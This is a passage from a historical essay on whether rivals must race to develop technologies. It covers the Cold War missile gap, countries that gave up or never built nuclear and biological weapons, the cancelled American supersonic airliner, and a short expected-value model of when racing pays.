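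That December the intelligence agencies moved up their forecast for the first ten Soviet ICBMs from 1960–61 to 1958–59, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). The forecasts below come from the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), later estimates by the same agencies, and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs the agencies expected |
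|---|---|
| December 1957 | 100 between mid-1959 and mid-1960; 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
| 1958 | 100 in 1960; 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| August 1960, for mid-1961 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) |
| August 1960, for mid-1963 | 200 (Army and Navy), 400 (CIA), 700 (Air Force) |
| September 1961 | 10–25 already in place; 75–125 by mid-1963 |

Even the lowest of the September 1961 figures was probably too high. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, puts the true number at four.

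The early forecasts estimated what Soviet factories could produce. In footnotes to the 1958 estimate, reprinted in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the analysts explained that they had chosen the numbers 100 and 500 arbitrarily and were not estimating how many missiles the Soviets wanted. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that people still compared what the Soviets *could* deploy with what the United States planned to deploy, and that the Defense Department began to give Congress a probable Soviet figure only in January 1960.

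By August 1960 the agencies still had not identified any operational launch sites outside the Soviet test ranges. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* records a complaint from the head of Army intelligence that his colleagues were rejecting this negative evidence as insufficient, and so overestimating the Soviet force. His Air Force counterpart reasoned from motives instead, believing that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and would build whatever it required.

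People on both sides gained from the higher numbers. The Air Force could use them to justify its own missiles and bombers. Senator John F. Kennedy used them in his presidential campaign, saying in October 1960 that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why, he replied that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power, which they did, and they built missiles in response.

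Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, counts 13 American ICBMs in 1960, when the Soviet Union had deployed two. The American total rose to 60 in 1961, 213 in 1962 and 627 in 1963. Most of that growth came after September 1961, when intelligence agencies knew that the gap did not exist. When the United States had 200 missiles ready to fire, at least twice the estimated Soviet force, TIME's *Defense 200 on Target* reported that the country was aiming for more than 1,000. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* includes a recording in which Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, privately told Kennedy that the gap was a myth that had done great harm.

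### Belfield's argument

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that both American programmes were based on a mistake and that their main effect was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner. He thinks the atomic bomb may have arrived a decade early, and the build-up of ICBMs about five years early. A peacetime government would have struggled to justify spending so much on a weapon that might not work. Without the fear of Germany, the bomb might have come after Stalin's death in 1953, when international controls were perhaps easier to agree on. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes the same argument more briefly and adds that the rush for ICBMs meant presidents sooner had only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

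The estimate of a decade for the bomb is a rather bold guess. Physicists in several countries knew about fission by 1939, and Britain had begun its own work on a bomb, so somebody might have built one by 1950 without a Manhattan Project. The estimate of five years for the missiles is easier to defend, since the Soviet build-up began about that much later.

Belfield accepts that he has the benefit of hindsight. In 1942 the Americans had to choose without knowing what Speer had decided, and Hitler might have ended up as the only one with atomic bombs. The Bulletin article calls the scientists "surely right" to press for the bomb on what they knew then. Einstein later regretted the letter, but he said that he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known that Germany would fail, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes him. The remaining disagreement concerns 1944 and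 late 1961, when better information had arrived and both programmes went on as before.

Another reply is that the relevant rival was the Soviet Union, not Germany. The Soviets tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than almost everyone in Washington had expected. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. So Americans could underestimate a rival as badly as they had overestimated Germany, and a country that had waited for proof of a Soviet programme might have waited too long.

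But the Soviet bomb is awkward evidence for this reply, because the Manhattan Project helped to produce it. Soviet agents inside the project sent home a great deal of information, and Hiroshima showed that such a bomb would work, which had been the most expensive question to settle. Soviet physicists had, however, begun on the problem during the war, and Gordin thinks shortages of uranium and heavy industry slowed them more than physics did. Stalin overcame those shortages by coercion, which harmed civilians on a scale Groves had not imagined. The Soviet Union would therefore probably have built a bomb eventually without American help, though it is hard to believe it would have done so by 1949.

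Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, a research institute close to the Air Force, objected to the usual story of the missile gap. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he points out that the Americans overestimated only the Soviet ICBMs and underestimated the shorter-range missiles facing Europe by about as much. The September 1961 intelligence estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives some support to this. It put the number of Soviet medium-range launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. Wohlstetter also compared 51 American predictions from 1962 onwards with what the Soviets later deployed, and found that the predictions were systematically too low over a much longer period than the roughly three years of the missile gap.

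His findings refute the idea that the Americans always exaggerated. They do less to justify the rush for ICBMs, since missiles that could reach Paris but not Nebraska did not threaten the bombers there, and the later Soviet build-up may have been partly a response to the American one. But they do show that "not racing" is too simple a description of the Soviet Union. The 1961 analysts believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 that their first ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and had pressed on with a better one.

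### When racing pays

Both decisions have the same structure, which a little arithmetic can show. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is racing, *L* the loss if the rival gets the weapon alone, and *C* the cost of racing. If racing is certain to prevent that loss, it pays when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose racing costs 10. The table gives the average loss from staying out, for two sizes of *L*.

| Chance that the rival is racing | Average loss if *L* = 100 | Average loss if *L* = 1,000 |
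|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 500 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 2% | 2 | 20 |

With a loss of 100, racing is worthwhile if the chance is above 10%, so it is clearly justified at 50% and a waste at 2%. With a loss of 1,000, it is worthwhile even at 2%. Groves reasoned roughly this way in 1944. He thought a German bomb would be so terrible that even a small chance of one justified racing, and no intelligence report could have reduced that chance to zero.

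This reasoning leaves out most of what belongs in *C*. The money was bearable at 0.4% of GDP, but *C* should also include the danger of living with the weapon afterwards and of rivals copying it. If that brings *C* to 100, a 2% chance that the rival is racing no longer justifies racing, even when *L* is 1,000. Racing may also fail. If it would prevent only half of the expected loss, the chance that the rival is racing has to be twice as high to justify it.

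Timing also matters, because money already spent can't be recovered and only the remaining cost counts. Suppose a project has spent 8 of its 10 units of cost and *L* is 100. Finishing it costs 2, so a 2% chance is now enough to break even, although it would not have justified starting. This is a reasonable argument for continuing in late 1944, but it does not apply to the dangers of the finished weapon, which a halt could have postponed.

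We can use the same numbers to estimate the value of reliable intelligence. At a probability of 50%, a government that must decide without knowing the truth races and pays 10. If it could learn the truth first, it would race only half the time and pay 5 on average. The intelligence is therefore worth up to 5, half the price of the project, provided that it arrives before the money is spent.

### How secrecy protects a wrong estimate

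A search that finds no bomb project should lower the estimated chance that one exists, even if it doesn't prove there is none. Suppose the chance of a German project starts at 50%, and that a search would miss a real project one time in five. After one search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 17% (0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5)). After a second it falls to about 4%, and after a third to below 1%. Anyone who dismisses each result as insufficient will stay at 50%. Real searches are less independent than this, because a rival who can fool one can probably fool the next, so the estimate should fall more slowly, but it should still fall.

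Secrecy interferes with this correction. A rival who hides everything also hides the absence of a weapon, and Khrushchev took advantage of that. Secrecy at home does as much damage. The security chief at Los Alamos made Rotblat promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving, and they agreed on a story about his wife in Poland. Colleagues who had also joined because of Germany never heard his reasons. The estimates of Soviet missiles were top secret, so voters in 1960 could not learn that the Army and Navy expected far fewer than the Air Force did.

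More access to secret information would not have corrected every mistake. Day rejects the popular belief that officials kept Kennedy uninformed about the missile gap until he took office, so Kennedy may simply have preferred the Air Force's figures. Gordin found that people with more secret information tended to make worse forecasts about the Soviet bomb. Groves, for example, knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he seems to have given no weight to the Soviet spies in his own project.

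### A condition believed and false

For the German bomb, most of the five conditions held. The weapon offered an enormous advantage, Hitler would surely have used it, and nobody could have negotiated a ban with him in 1942. The Allies had partial substitutes for racing, since they could sabotage German work, as they did at a heavy-water plant in Norway, or win the war first, as they eventually did, but they could not rely on either. The condition that the rival would get the weapon did not hold, but the Americans believed it did, and that belief was enough for them to decide to race.

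In the missile gap, the same condition was false when it mattered, and the other conditions were weaker too. Gartner counts almost 7,000 warheads that American bombers could deliver in 1960, and 34 missiles on submarines that the Soviet Union could hardly have found in a surprise attack. The 1958 estimate assumed that the Soviet Union did not intend to start a general war. So even a real Soviet lead in ICBMs might not have been fatal, although it could have made Soviet threats more effective.

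The countries that did without the bomb in the 1940s fared very differently. Germany lost to conventional armies before anyone had a bomb to use, so deciding not to build one made little difference, and its advisers were right that a German bomb would have come too late. Japan suffered terribly from the American monopoly, though it was already close to defeat. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years the Soviets hurried to build their own bomb. Stalin had a vast army in Europe, and the American stockpile was small at first, with 11 warheads in 1946 and 235 in 1949.

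## Nuclear and biological weapons that states gave up or never built

Many countries could have built nuclear weapons, but only ten ever have, and nine have them today. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The develop-or-die claim implies a similar forecast, because each country that builds the bomb gives its neighbours a reason to follow.

### Two lists of 31 countries

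*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one, and 10 that acquired weapons they could deliver. The line between exploring and launching is blurred, and another summary of the paper gives 16 programmes instead of 17. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) also counts 31 countries, but these are countries that, between 1939 and 2012, acquired a plant to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, the hardest step in making a bomb. Ten of them went on to build a bomb.

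The two totals match by coincidence. Bleek's list includes governments that showed interest in a bomb, whether or not they owned any equipment. Fuhrmann and Tkach list countries with equipment, including the Netherlands, which enriches uranium for power stations and has shown no serious interest in a bomb. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that more countries are considering enrichment because they worry about supply, as Russia has over 40% of the world's capacity.

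The list of countries that had a plant is more useful for testing the develop-or-die claim than the list of countries that explored the bomb, because some of the 21 that explored it without acquiring it may have been unable to build it. Inability is a less likely explanation for the 21 that had a plant and stopped, though it still applies to some of them. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* (2020) objects that a single experimental plant is enough to put a country on the plant list, and that this list includes Iraq and Libya, which both failed to build a bomb. Neither list shows whether a country had a dangerous rival.

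Interest in nuclear weapons also fell over time. The same article cites figures that 24 of 58 countries with sufficient economic means (41%) engaged in nuclear weapons activities before 1968, compared with 13 of 83 (16%) afterwards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, let five countries keep their bombs, while the other members promised not to build any and accepted inspections. The article attributes much of the decline to the treaty. But an essay on the history site Bunk describes the early treaty as a weak barrier, because it lacked effective verification and several countries with active programmes stayed out. American protection of its allies probably also explains part of the decline.

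### Sweden

Sweden was neutral in the Cold War and feared a Soviet invasion across the Baltic. In 1954 its supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly asked for nuclear weapons. Sweden had uranium in its shale, and its engineers were planning reactors that could run on unenriched uranium and produce plutonium. By the late 1950s, defence researchers thought they could build a bomb by the mid-1960s. Planners considered a force of about 100 small weapons for use against invasion fleets and the ports they would sail from.

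Sweden's governing Social Democrats disagreed about whether to build a nuclear bomb. Tage Erlander, the prime minister, at first leaned towards building one, while the party's women's federation campaigned against it. In 1958 the government postponed the decision. It ruled out work on building a bomb but allowed research into protection against one, and this research taught Swedish scientists much of what they would have needed to build their own. Over the next few years many officers lost their enthusiasm because the bomb would have taken money from aircraft and ships. Some critics argued that a small arsenal would make Sweden an early target for Soviet nuclear weapons. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

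Sweden meets the criteria in section 1 for an abstainer that survived despite having reason to fear a powerful nuclear-armed neighbour. The Soviet Union never attacked it. Sweden had conscription and one of the largest air forces in the world, which would have inflicted heavy losses on an invader. It was also more likely to receive outside help than its neutrality implied. From 1960, American policy was to be ready to assist Sweden against a Soviet attack, although no treaty required this, and Swedish officers secretly prepared to receive Western forces.

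Sweden joined NATO in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its leaders had evidently stopped trusting informal security arrangements, but they chose an alliance rather than their own nuclear weapons.

### South Africa

South Africa built nuclear weapons and then took them apart. It mined uranium and developed its own method of enriching it. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and American and Soviet pressure stopped the test. By 1989 the country had six bombs and part of a seventh, all of the simple type dropped on Hiroshima.

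South Africa's white minority government feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa, especially the Cuban troops who had arrived in Angola in 1975, and apartheid had left it with few allies. It meant to use its six bombs to force Western governments to protect it, not to win a war. If an invasion threatened, it planned to reveal the bombs privately to those governments, and to test one if they still refused to help.

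The danger then receded as the Cubans began to leave Angola under an agreement of December 1988 and the Soviet Union lost interest in the region. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered the bombs dismantled because he wanted to end South Africa's isolation. The country joined the NPT in 1991, and he told the public about the bombs in 1993. Critics suspect that he also wanted to keep the bombs from the African National Congress, which won power in 1994.

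Nobody attacked South Africa after it gave up its nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence against the develop-or-die claim, since no neighbour had the bomb or an army strong enough to invade. The case is better evidence that a government can give up a technology once its reason for having it has gone.

### Libya, Iraq and Ukraine

Other countries without nuclear weapons fared much worse. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, gave up a secret nuclear programme in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. North Korea's government said that year that the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before invading it.

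Gaddafi had no bomb to give up. He had bought centrifuges and a weapon design from a Pakistani smuggling network, but many of the parts were still in their crates. It is uncertain whether Libya could have finished a bomb by 2011 if he had continued the program. If it had, NATO would probably have been much more reluctant to intervene, though the bomb would have been little use against rebels in his own cities.

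Iraq's weapons programme led other countries to attack it. Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret effort. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, an American-led coalition defeated it in 1991, and international inspectors dismantled what they found. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, saying that Saddam Hussein still had weapons of mass destruction, but he had no nuclear, biological or chemical arsenal left. Iraq had complied under compulsion and had previously concealed so much that few governments believed it. A working nuclear bomb might well have prevented the invasion, but so might convincing proof that Iraq had no programme.

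The first dispute about Ukraine is whether it ever had nuclear weapons. *Atomic Ambiguity* refers to thirteen countries that have or once had them, while Bleek counts ten. The extra three are presumably Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet warheads on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads on its territory, more than any country except Russia and the United States.

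Ukraine could not fire the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. The *Danger Zone* article describes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as having limited physical control of the weapons and limited access to launch codes. An agreement of December 1991 required the Russian president to consult the leaders of all three countries before any launch, but Ukraine had no means of enforcing this.

However, Ukrainian troops guarded the bases, a factory in Dnipro had built some of the missiles, and a firm in Kharkiv had designed guidance systems. With time, Ukraine's engineers could perhaps have replaced the Russian controls. But the country had no plant for making or servicing warheads, its economy was collapsing, and both Russia and the United States wanted the weapons removed. John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should still keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia might attack it.

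In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but not to fight for Ukraine if it was attacked. The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

Mearsheimer was right about the danger. But Ukraine gave up only the chance to try to build a working deterrent, and Russia could have seen the work and attacked before it was finished, so it is harder to say that Ukraine threw a deterrent away. The case is at least strong evidence that written promises are a poor substitute for an ally or a weapon.

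### North Korea and Iran

North Korea reached the opposite conclusion to Gaddafi's. It joined the NPT in 1985 while working on a bomb, later left the treaty, and carried out its first test in 2006. No one has invaded it since, but no one had invaded it in the half-century before the test either. It had China as an ally and enough artillery near Seoul to kill a great many people, which was one reason the United States decided against bombing its reactor in 1994. The bomb may have added to North Korea's security, but the country's survival does not prove that it needed the bomb. The weapons program has also brought sanctions and poverty on North Koreans.

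Iran came close to a nuclear bomb without building one. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that before June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, short of the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. That stockpile contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, the explosive isotope. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, uses 25 kilograms as its benchmark for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the uranium further. Iran denied wanting nuclear weapons, and its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had declared them forbidden under Islamic law.

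Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), they destroyed or badly damaged all its enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. They attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei that day, as Israel National News' *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* reports. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but negotiations over nuclear limits never got going. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* says that in November inspectors still could not establish where the enriched uranium was.

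By early December the American navy was blockading Iranian ports. Iran was refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, until its enemies met seven conditions. American officials said the strait was open, but CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that attacks on ships had pushed oil prices well over 30% above their pre-war level. President Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

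Many Iranians now want a bomb. In October the country's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said the leadership was considering whether to end the ban on nuclear weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Rezaei says Tehran considering ending nuclear weapon ban, no decision yet*. In November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, asked the authorities to discuss leaving the NPT. The foreign ministry replied that no one had told it of any decision to leave, according to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

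In *We Must Not Fall into the Trap of Building an Atomic Bomb*, the former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian considers the Non-Proliferation Treaty's double standards unjust, but thinks that a decision to build could expose Iran to attack before the bomb could deter anyone. If an enemy that knows about the project has a 5% chance of attacking it each month, a one-year project has a 54% chance of finishing undisturbed (0.95 to the twelfth power), and a two-year project has a 29% chance. A government already attacked twice may reply that its enemies will attack anyway. In that case, building adds little to the danger, and the argument depends on whether Iran could keep the project secret.

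Iran's experience fits poorly with another finding by Fuhrmann and Tkach, who report preliminary evidence that being able to build a bomb makes a country less likely to be the target of a military dispute. In their main model, which covers 1945 to 2000, the risk is nearly 40% lower for such countries. They warn that this is a correlation. Countries such as Canada and the Netherlands may rarely be attacked for reasons unrelated to their nuclear plants.

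There are also too few disasters to support firm conclusions. Foreign forces helped overthrow the governments of two of the 21 countries on the list that never built a bomb (Iraq and Libya), and of none of the ten that did. If the bomb made no difference, both overthrown governments would still be among the 21 about 45% of the time (21/31 × 20/30). The details of each case are therefore better evidence than the totals.

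### Biological weapons after 1969

The United States gave up its biological weapons while the Soviet Union kept developing them. The United States had worked on them since 1943, and trials in the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect people over a very large area. President Nixon still renounced the weapons in November 1969 and ordered the stocks destroyed.

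His reasons were mostly practical. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread back to the side that released them. The United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so it did not need germs to deter one. Officials also saw that biological weapons were cheap. If the United States perfected them, poorer countries might copy them and gain the ability to kill millions of Americans, which they could not otherwise afford. So a leading power can have a selfish reason to hold back a technology that would narrow its lead.

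In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing or keeping such weapons but provided for no inspections. It then secretly enlarged its programme. From about 1973 Biopreparat, an organisation posing as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, hired thousands of scientists to work on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Its deputy head, Ken Alibek, who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon when he renounced biological weapons. They were competing with an American weapons programme that had ended, much as the Manhattan Project's scientists were with Germany's by 1944.

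The Soviet lead in biological weapons was large, but it is hard to find anything the country gained from it. Weapons can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about them, and Soviet leaders could not reveal theirs without admitting that they had broken the treaty. They never used them against the United States. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. The Soviet Union broke up twelve years later, and other governments worried about where its scientists and germ cultures would go.

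The Soviet lead in biological weapons might have mattered in a war. By Alibek's account, Soviet planners intended to use some of the diseases against American cities in an all-out conflict, and the United States had stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972. But an American biological arsenal would not have protected those cities. At most, it would have let the United States threaten retaliation, which it could already do with nuclear weapons. Vaccines, masks and early detection would have helped, and the renunciation allowed research on all of them.

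### Whether restraint depends on an ally

A sceptic can reconcile most of this restraint with the develop-or-die claim by arguing that states forgo a weapon only if it would be of little use to them or if an ally protects them with its own. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, hostile forces were leaving South Africa's region, and Sweden expected American help if attacked.

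Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, classify would-be nuclear states by the threat they faced, their strength relative to their enemies, and the protection they had from allies. They argue that a state builds the bomb only if it faces a serious threat that no ally reliably protects it against, and is strong enough or protected enough to keep an enemy from attacking before the bomb is finished. The theory fits Iraq and Iran well. It also implies that some countries go without the bomb because trying to build it would be more dangerous than not having it, contrary to the develop-or-die claim.

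The table sets out how the main abstainers fared.

| Abstainer | Rival or attacker with the weapon | What happened | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, from 1968 | Soviet Union, later Russia | No attack | Own forces, likely American help, NATO from 2024 |
| South Africa, from 1991 | None in the region | No attack | Strongest army in the region |
| United States, biological weapons, from 1969 | Soviet Union | No attack | Nuclear weapons |
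| Iraq, from 1991 | United States, Britain | Invasion in 2003 | A weakened army |
| Ukraine, from 1996 | Russia | Invasions in 2014 and 2022 | Written promises, own army, later Western arms |
| Libya, from 2003 | United States, Britain, France | Bombing in 2011 | Better relations with the West |
| Iran, without a bomb | Israel, United States | Bombing in 2025 and 2026 | Missiles, threat to oil shipping |

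The attackers all used conventional bombs and troops, and the United States would have defeated Iraq in 2003 without nuclear weapons. So these cases do not meet the condition that a rival uses the refused technology against the abstainer, unlike the case of the tribes that Hongi attacked with muskets. Lacking a weapon that might have deterred a conventional attack was a real loss for these countries, but it mattered because they had a powerful enemy, not because that enemy had nuclear weapons. Ukraine is a partial exception, because Russian nuclear threats have made Western governments more cautious about helping it.

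Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Wellerstein notes in *Proliferation, Nuclear* that Israel is widely considered to have had the bomb since the 1960s, yet Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973. Egypt had explored building a bomb and dropped the idea. It recovered its lost territory under a 1979 peace treaty and has lived beside a nuclear-armed former enemy ever since. It had Soviet support in 1973 and American aid later, but neither country promised to defend it with nuclear weapons.

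If protection by a nuclear-armed ally makes it safe to go without the bomb, the develop-or-die claim applies to far fewer countries. Dozens could then decline the bomb indefinitely, though the allies protecting them could not. But the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan to end secret bomb programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, so their restraint does not prove that they felt safe. An ally can also withdraw its protection. The *Danger Zone* article describes doubts during Trump's first presidency about whether the United States would still defend Japan and South Korea, and worries that both might build bombs as a result.

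Argentina and Brazil never built nuclear weapons, though neither relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection from the other. Both built enrichment plants in secret under military rule, and each was suspicious of the other. After civilian governments returned, their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency whose inspectors check the plants on both sides. The inspectors were much easier to believe, though, because the two countries had not fought a war against each other since the nineteenth century.

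## The American supersonic airliner and other civil technologies left undeveloped

Supporters of civil technologies also warn that a country which declines them will fall behind. American officials made this argument for a supersonic airliner in the 1960s. Congress ended the project in 1971, while Britain and France went on to fly Concorde and the Soviet Union flew the Tu-144. We can therefore compare the officials' forecasts with what happened.

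### The threat from Concorde

Britain and France announced Concorde in November 1962. *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) describes how Najeeb Halaby, head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), used the news to lobby President Kennedy. Halaby warned that a successful Concorde would end American leadership in civil aviation, eliminate more than 50,000 American jobs and perhaps leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers for supersonic military aircraft. On 4 June 1963 Pan American, the leading American international airline, announced an order for six Concordes. The next day Kennedy committed the government to building a better aircraft.

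The American airliner was to carry about 300 passengers at 1,800 miles per hour, compared with Concorde's 112 at about 1,400. No manufacturer would finance it alone, so the government agreed to pay 75% of the cost, and later 90%. Opponents replied that an aircraft too risky for its own makers was not worth having (Bugos, 1976, *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*).

Many officials doubted that the race mattered. George Kennan, then ambassador to Yugoslavia, called flying to Paris in two hours rather than six a "matter of supreme unimportance", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the decision. Two financial advisers, Eugene Black and Stanley Osborne, reported in December 1963 that a superior aircraft could arrive two or three years after Concorde and still win most of the market. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, who took over airliner policy in 1964,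 also thought the United States could accept being late. He told the FAA to report anything it was doing differently because of Concorde. No major American official considered the Tu-144 a serious commercial threat, although it was the first supersonic airliner to fly.

The FAA's best evidence for the threat was that airlines were ordering Concordes, but the airlines were acting largely on what they expected to happen. Juan Trippe, Pan American's president, called his order "a sort of an insurance program" in case the American aircraft was late. TWA's president said in 1966 that the airline "would love to skip the Concorde" but could not wait more than 18 months longer for the American aircraft.

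The Americans and Europeans might have been able to agree to slow down together. Stephen Enke, an economist working for McNamara, went to Paris and London in January 1966 to explore such an agreement, and found British officials resigned to losing money on Concorde. Somebody leaked his discussions to the British press, and the FAA responded by collecting favourable reviews of Concorde's progress. The Americans had also rejected several European proposals for cooperation.

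The project then ran into technical trouble, and in 1968 Boeing gave up the movable wings that had helped it win the contract. The new design's sonic boom, the thunder-like shock wave that follows a supersonic aircraft, was about 40% more intense. The expected price rose from $10–15 million per aircraft in 1963 to $37 million. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to end funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. The House briefly revived the project in May before the Senate ended it for good. The Senate's reasons were possible damage to the ozone layer and climate, noise, doubtful commercial prospects, and the use of public money on something that would benefit few people.

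### How the forecasts turned out

The table combines Horwitch's account with American Heritage (2000), HistoryNet and Jalopnik's *President Kennedy's Pursuit For A Supersonic Airliner Was Doomed From The Start*.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Halaby, 1962: the United States loses its leadership in civil aviation | Boeing led the market for decades with slower aircraft |
| Halaby, 1962: Concorde costs more than 50,000 American jobs | Concorde took almost no sales; the cancellation itself idled 13,000 workers |
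| Halaby, 1962: the United States may need foreign supersonic military aircraft | American firms kept building their own |
| Memorandum to Kennedy: Concorde enters service in January 1970 | It entered service in 1976 |
| Enke's group, 1965: American makers sell 100-odd supersonic airliners by 1985 | They built none, and two airlines flew 14 Concordes |
| Senator Barry Goldwater, 1971: the United States loses its lead in airframes within ten years | It still led in 1981 |

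Sixteen airlines once held options on 74 Concordes. Pan American and TWA dropped theirs in 1973, and only Air France and British Airways, both state-owned, bought any. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* counts 20 Concordes and 17 Tu-144s built, and notes that the two airlines paid far less than the list price. British Airways later made operating profits on its Concordes, but only after taxpayers had paid to develop them. The Tu-144 carried passengers on one domestic route for about seven months.

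The airlines preferred the Boeing 747, which used less fuel than Concorde and could seat up to 452 people, compared with about 100. Boeing had begun the 747 as a stopgap until supersonic aircraft arrived. The company still came close to bankruptcy, and National Security Journal's *At 2,071 MPH, Boeing's 2707 Was Faster and Bigger Than Concorde* says it laid off more than 60,000 workers. Most of those layoffs probably came from the slump in air travel and cuts in space spending, since HistoryNet attributes only 13,000 lost jobs across the industry to the cancellation.

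American manufacturers later lost ground, but to other subsonic aircraft. Lockheed left the airliner business in the 1980s after losing money on a subsonic wide-body, and the European company Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time in 2003. Concorde may have helped Airbus by teaching French and British firms to build an airliner together, but they could have learned that by working on a commercially successful aircraft instead.

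The American airliner would probably have lost money too. Airlines had reserved 122 aircraft, but they had secured most of these with refundable deposits of $200,000, about half a percent of the final price. The government had spent about $1 billion, and two flying prototypes would have cost at least another $500 million. Spread over the 100 sales that Enke's group expected, that $1.5 billion comes to $15 million per aircraft, about 40% of the price, before the cost of certification and preparing for production. Halaby himself later concluded that the airliner would have been "a financial disaster for all concerned".

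No American supersonic airliner had entered service by 2026. The best-known attempt is Overture, a 60-to-80-passenger design by the Colorado company Boom Supersonic. Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, and that June President Trump ordered regulators to lift the 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States. Boom relies mainly on private investors. A congressional subcommittee had said in 1973 that supersonic airliners should return with mainly private funding, if technical progress ever made one attractive enough.

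### Larger temptations

We can learn little from the airliner about whether people can resist a technology that really would be profitable. AI Impacts, a research group that mainly studies the future of artificial intelligence, has looked for cases of such resistance. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines them as cases in which an actor might have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but declined it because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, published three case studies in 2023.

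| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What did the stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups prevented experiments |
| Nuclear power, United States | $16 billion and up to 20,000 lives a year | Increasingly strict and changing safety rules |
| Nuclear power, Germany (half its plants) | About $3 billion and 1,100 lives a year | A government decision after the Fukushima accident of 2011 |
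| Covid vaccine trials with deliberate infection | Trillions of dollars and at least hundreds of thousands of lives | Ethics boards and regulators |

The geoengineering study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), concerns a plan to spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Heninger puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit at most of the damage that global warming would otherwise cause. But he estimates that a large country would gain only about $10 billion a year, between a thousandth and a hundredth of the world's benefit. If its rival cooled the planet, a country that abstained would get the cooling for free, though the particles might disrupt its rainfall. So most countries have a reason not to spend the money if a rival does, as in the game in section 1 where an ally protects the abstainer.

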